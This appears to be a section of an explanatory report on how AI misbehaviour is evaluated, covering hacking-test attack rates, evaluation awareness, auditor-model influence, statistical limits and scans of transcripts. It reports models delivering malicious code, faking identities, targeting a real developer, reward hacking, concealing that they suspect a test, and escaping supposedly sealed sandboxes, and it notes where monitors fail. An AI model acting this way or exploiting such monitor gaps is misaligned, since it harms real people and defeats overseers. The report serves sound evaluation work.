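Results for a single model vary between tests as well. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of these runs, but it often continued the attack in the replay. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's own simulations. The tests counted different things, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a reader who saw only one result would badly misjudge the others.

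The starting point probably explains much of the difference between the institute's two tests. In the replay, the model takes over an attack already well advanced, while in the new scenarios it has to think of attacking on its own. UK AISI makes the same distinction when it tests whether models sabotage safety research. Some runs begin with an ordinary task, and others begin after earlier reasoning and actions have started the sabotage. Auditors need both kinds of test because a model that rarely starts an attack may still continue one.

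### Where a test differs from real use

A test task can differ from the behaviour it stands in for in several ways at once:

- What the evaluator asks. A question about an action measures what a model knows or will say. Only a task in which the model can take the action measures whether it does.
- Tools and stakes. A simulated internet lets an evaluator watch an attack without endangering anyone, but the model may notice the simulation. Commercial products also have safeguards that the July test had switched off. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the institute's view that its conditions don't reflect commercial use.
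- Length. Mythos 5's answers about the maintainer got worse as the attack went on. A test with one prompt and one response, such as AILuminate, can't detect a change like that.
- Users. The institute's tests presented a hacking exercise. Most people use chatbots for other things, and a rate from one group of tasks doesn't apply to the rest.
- Grader. The result depends on where the grader draws the line. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs in the new scenarios but tried to deliver malicious code in only 8%.
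- Rarity. A failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks will probably not appear in a test with 1,000 runs.

The mix of users affects whether an evaluator finds a problem. Suppose that 1% of a product's tasks are long security jobs, and that the model does something harmful in 5% of those and never in other tasks. The overall rate is then 0.05%. A test of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from real use has about a 61% chance of finding no failures, while a test of 1,000 security jobs would find about 50. The test of security jobs is better for finding the problem, but the evaluator needs to know how people use the product to convert the 5% into a rate for all users.

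Benchmark makers often seem to neglect such questions. In *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found weaknesses in how papers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored results. Only about 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* recommends that benchmark makers define the behaviour first, choose tasks that represent it, and explain why the score supports their claim. To follow this advice, the institute would have to argue that its 100 scenarios resemble the situations in which companies use such agents. The institute claims only that its findings apply to hacking challenges.

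### What a test with no failures can rule out

Suppose a model has a true failure rate of *p* and an evaluator runs *n* independent tests. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, the evaluator sets this chance to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. If people gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it could fail on up to 3,000 of them. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, an evaluator would need about 300,000 runs without a failure.

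Real tests usually prove less than this because their runs aren't independent. Opus 5.5's 300 runs without an attack were three runs on each of 100 scenarios. Its true attack rate could be as high as 1% if all 300 runs were independent, or 3% if the three runs on each scenario always turned out the same way, since there would then be only 100 independent results. The right limit is somewhere between the two.

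The limit also doubles if the grader catches only half of all failures, and it can rise even more if the model recognises tests. Suppose the model recognises 900 of 1,000 tests and behaves well in those whatever its usual conduct. Only the other 100 runs then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the limit is 3% instead of 0.3%.

### Why an unseen item can still look like a test

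Evaluation awareness doesn't require a leak, because a model may recognise an item as a test even if it has never seen it before. The user's problem may be implausibly neat, the files may contain no clutter, or a tempting chance to misbehave may appear at just the right moment. Encrypted hardware hides the test items from the developer, but it doesn't remove these clues.

An agent's computing environment can also reveal that it is being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI described an agent it had placed in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research.

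In the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues directly measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from each source, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one from each source, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%.

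That study asked models to look for tests. Järviniemi and colleagues measured both whether models raised the possibility of a test during a task and whether they recognised one when asked about the task's purpose. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs on the new scenarios, but when asked afterwards what the task was for, it correctly identified such a test 45% of the time. As with the questions about harm, the model's answers to direct questions did not reliably show what it had considered while working.

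A model's written reasoning can also leave out its suspicion that it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine the internal activity of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. The results indicated that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. Counts of test awareness based on written reasoning are therefore likely to be too low.

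A test can overstate the danger if a model attacks more freely than it would in real use because it thinks its targets are fake, or understate the danger if the model acts more carefully because it thinks somebody is checking its behaviour. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of its runs, and the other models in fewer than 10%.

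The newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5 and were also much better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. Anthropic benefits if its training gets the credit. The institute was investigating a test that it had set up badly, so it might prefer to dwell on the model's faults. The two shared their findings, and the institute is giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review. On the published evidence, the institute seems right not to credit training alone, because its test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

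A model that believes it is in a simulation can still do harm. In July Mythos 5 treated a real person as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models reasoned that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. They advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model writes that nothing is real, because a company can't assume that a model will attack only when its targets are fake.

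### When a model runs the test

The institute used Petri, a program in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and simulates everything the tested model encounters, including users, files and command output. Another model usually judges the transcript. Simulation lets evaluators run thousands of long tests without risk, but it also gives the auditor a great deal of influence over the result.

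Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how much that influence matters. They paired two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, with two tested models, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and ran about 20 audits for each combination and condition. Three other models scored the behaviour from 1 to 10. One behaviour was reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to finish an impossible coding task.

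The same models were tested throughout. When the auditor could draw on a real software project, the average reward-hacking score fell in two of the four pairings, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. In the other two, it was already close to the minimum. When the auditor could read transcripts of the tested model on a related benchmark, the scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

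The transcripts were probably not the main cause of the increase, because most of it remained when the researchers gave the auditor only the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark. The abstract may have given the auditor better ideas for tempting a model to cheat. The effect also disappeared when the researchers described the same behaviour differently, and neither the transcripts nor the abstract had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests.

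The institute's 60% rate for Mythos 5 comes from one set of scenarios with one auditor, Opus 5, and a different set-up might have produced 30% or 80%. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started from the same 100 scenarios. However, Opus 5, an Anthropic model, also classified the transcripts, including its own and those of other Anthropic models. Human reviewers could check a random sample of its classifications for each company's models to see whether it was more lenient with Anthropic's.

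### Matched pairs

An evaluator can learn a good deal without knowing how often a behaviour occurs in real use, by giving a model two versions of a task that differ in only one respect. The institute did this with its edited summaries, and Transluce did it in an experiment that varied only who the user appeared to be.

Suppose a developer suspects that its model does worse work when it helps with safety research. The developer could write coding tasks and present each one twice, once as safety research and once as work on making models more capable. If the model completed 10% of the tasks when they were described as safety research and 16% when they were described as capabilities work, and there were enough tasks to rule out chance, the description would be the likely cause, because the work was the same.

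A score of 10% alone would look like a lack of skill, but the matched version would show that the model could do better. The comparison would not explain why the model did worse under the safety framing.

Comparing pairs also takes fewer runs than searching for rare failures. If the two groups contained unrelated tasks, an evaluator would need about 490 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 16%. Fewer are usually enough when both groups contain the same tasks, because differences in difficulty cancel out.

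The method can detect only the effects of factors the evaluator thought to vary. Also, if the model recognises one version as a test more often than the other, the gap between them may be partly due to evaluation awareness. The evaluator can check for this by asking a separate group of models, or people, to guess which version is the test.

The privacy risk is low because evaluators can write the tasks themselves. It rises if they copy tasks from users' conversations to make the tasks more natural, and they then need permission or must remove names and other identifying details.

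### Realistic settings

Making a test look more like real work should reduce evaluation awareness, but it can also have other effects. In the two pairings where a real software project lowered the reward-hacking score, judges also rated the scenarios as more realistic, up from 6.3 to 7.5 out of 10 in one and from 6.8 to 8.3 in the other. The tested models may cheat less in realistic surroundings. The project may also have restricted the auditor's choice of scenarios, leaving it fewer ways to tempt the models. Slater and colleagues raise the second possibility but didn't test it.

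The real internet is the most realistic setting for a test, but the July incident shows why evaluators can't use it freely. Anthropic notes that internet access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests. That change is surely right, because strangers online never agreed to be part of an experiment. It also means that future tests will depend more on simulations, which models are getting better at recognising.

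Making a test realistic can also compromise other people's privacy, because the most convincing simulated office for an agent would contain real emails, customer records and chat logs. Evaluators can instead use public code, a volunteer company's files or invented documents. Invented documents protect privacy best but are the easiest to recognise as fake.

### Checks against deployment records

The most direct way to find out what a model does in real use is to examine records of that use, which are numerous enough to reveal rare behaviour. If a search that missed no failures found none in 300,000 independent conversations, the failure rate would be below about one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

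The searches so far have mostly covered companies' and evaluators' own tests and not customers' conversations. The institute has scanned about 40,000 old evaluation transcripts, according to iTnews. Anthropic worked on a much larger scale after it discovered that Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests that it believed were sealed off from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches:

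- The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth.
- It then took roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. One scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

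Scans of 481 million transcripts can't prove that nothing else happened, because they find only what they can recognise. If a model wrongly concludes that its target is fake, a monitor that reads its reasoning may reach the same conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, for this reason, Anthropic's usual monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's own incidents. A monitor that looked only at the model's actions might do better. Evaluators could test this by planting known cases among the records and counting how many the monitor finds.

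Customers' conversations would be better evidence on this question than internal tests, but they contain private details about people's health, jobs and families. A developer can limit the intrusion by running an automated search on its own systems and giving the auditor only the counts. The auditor then has to trust the search, as in the trial with EleutherAI's documents. Somebody still has to read a flagged conversation to check whether it contains a real failure, and when failures are rare, nearly all the flagged conversations may be false alarms. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a failure, and a monitor catches every failure but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other conversations, about 99% of those it flags will contain no failure.

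The institute and Anthropic dealt with a smaller version of this problem when they shared the July transcripts, which contained details about the people Mythos 5 had targeted. A few researchers at each organisation could read the full text, and a larger group worked from redacted copies. Similarly, a small team bound by confidentiality could read flagged conversations in customers' records. The auditor would still need the kind of access to internal records that METR had to negotiate with Anthropic. Users would also need to know that a stranger might read their conversations.
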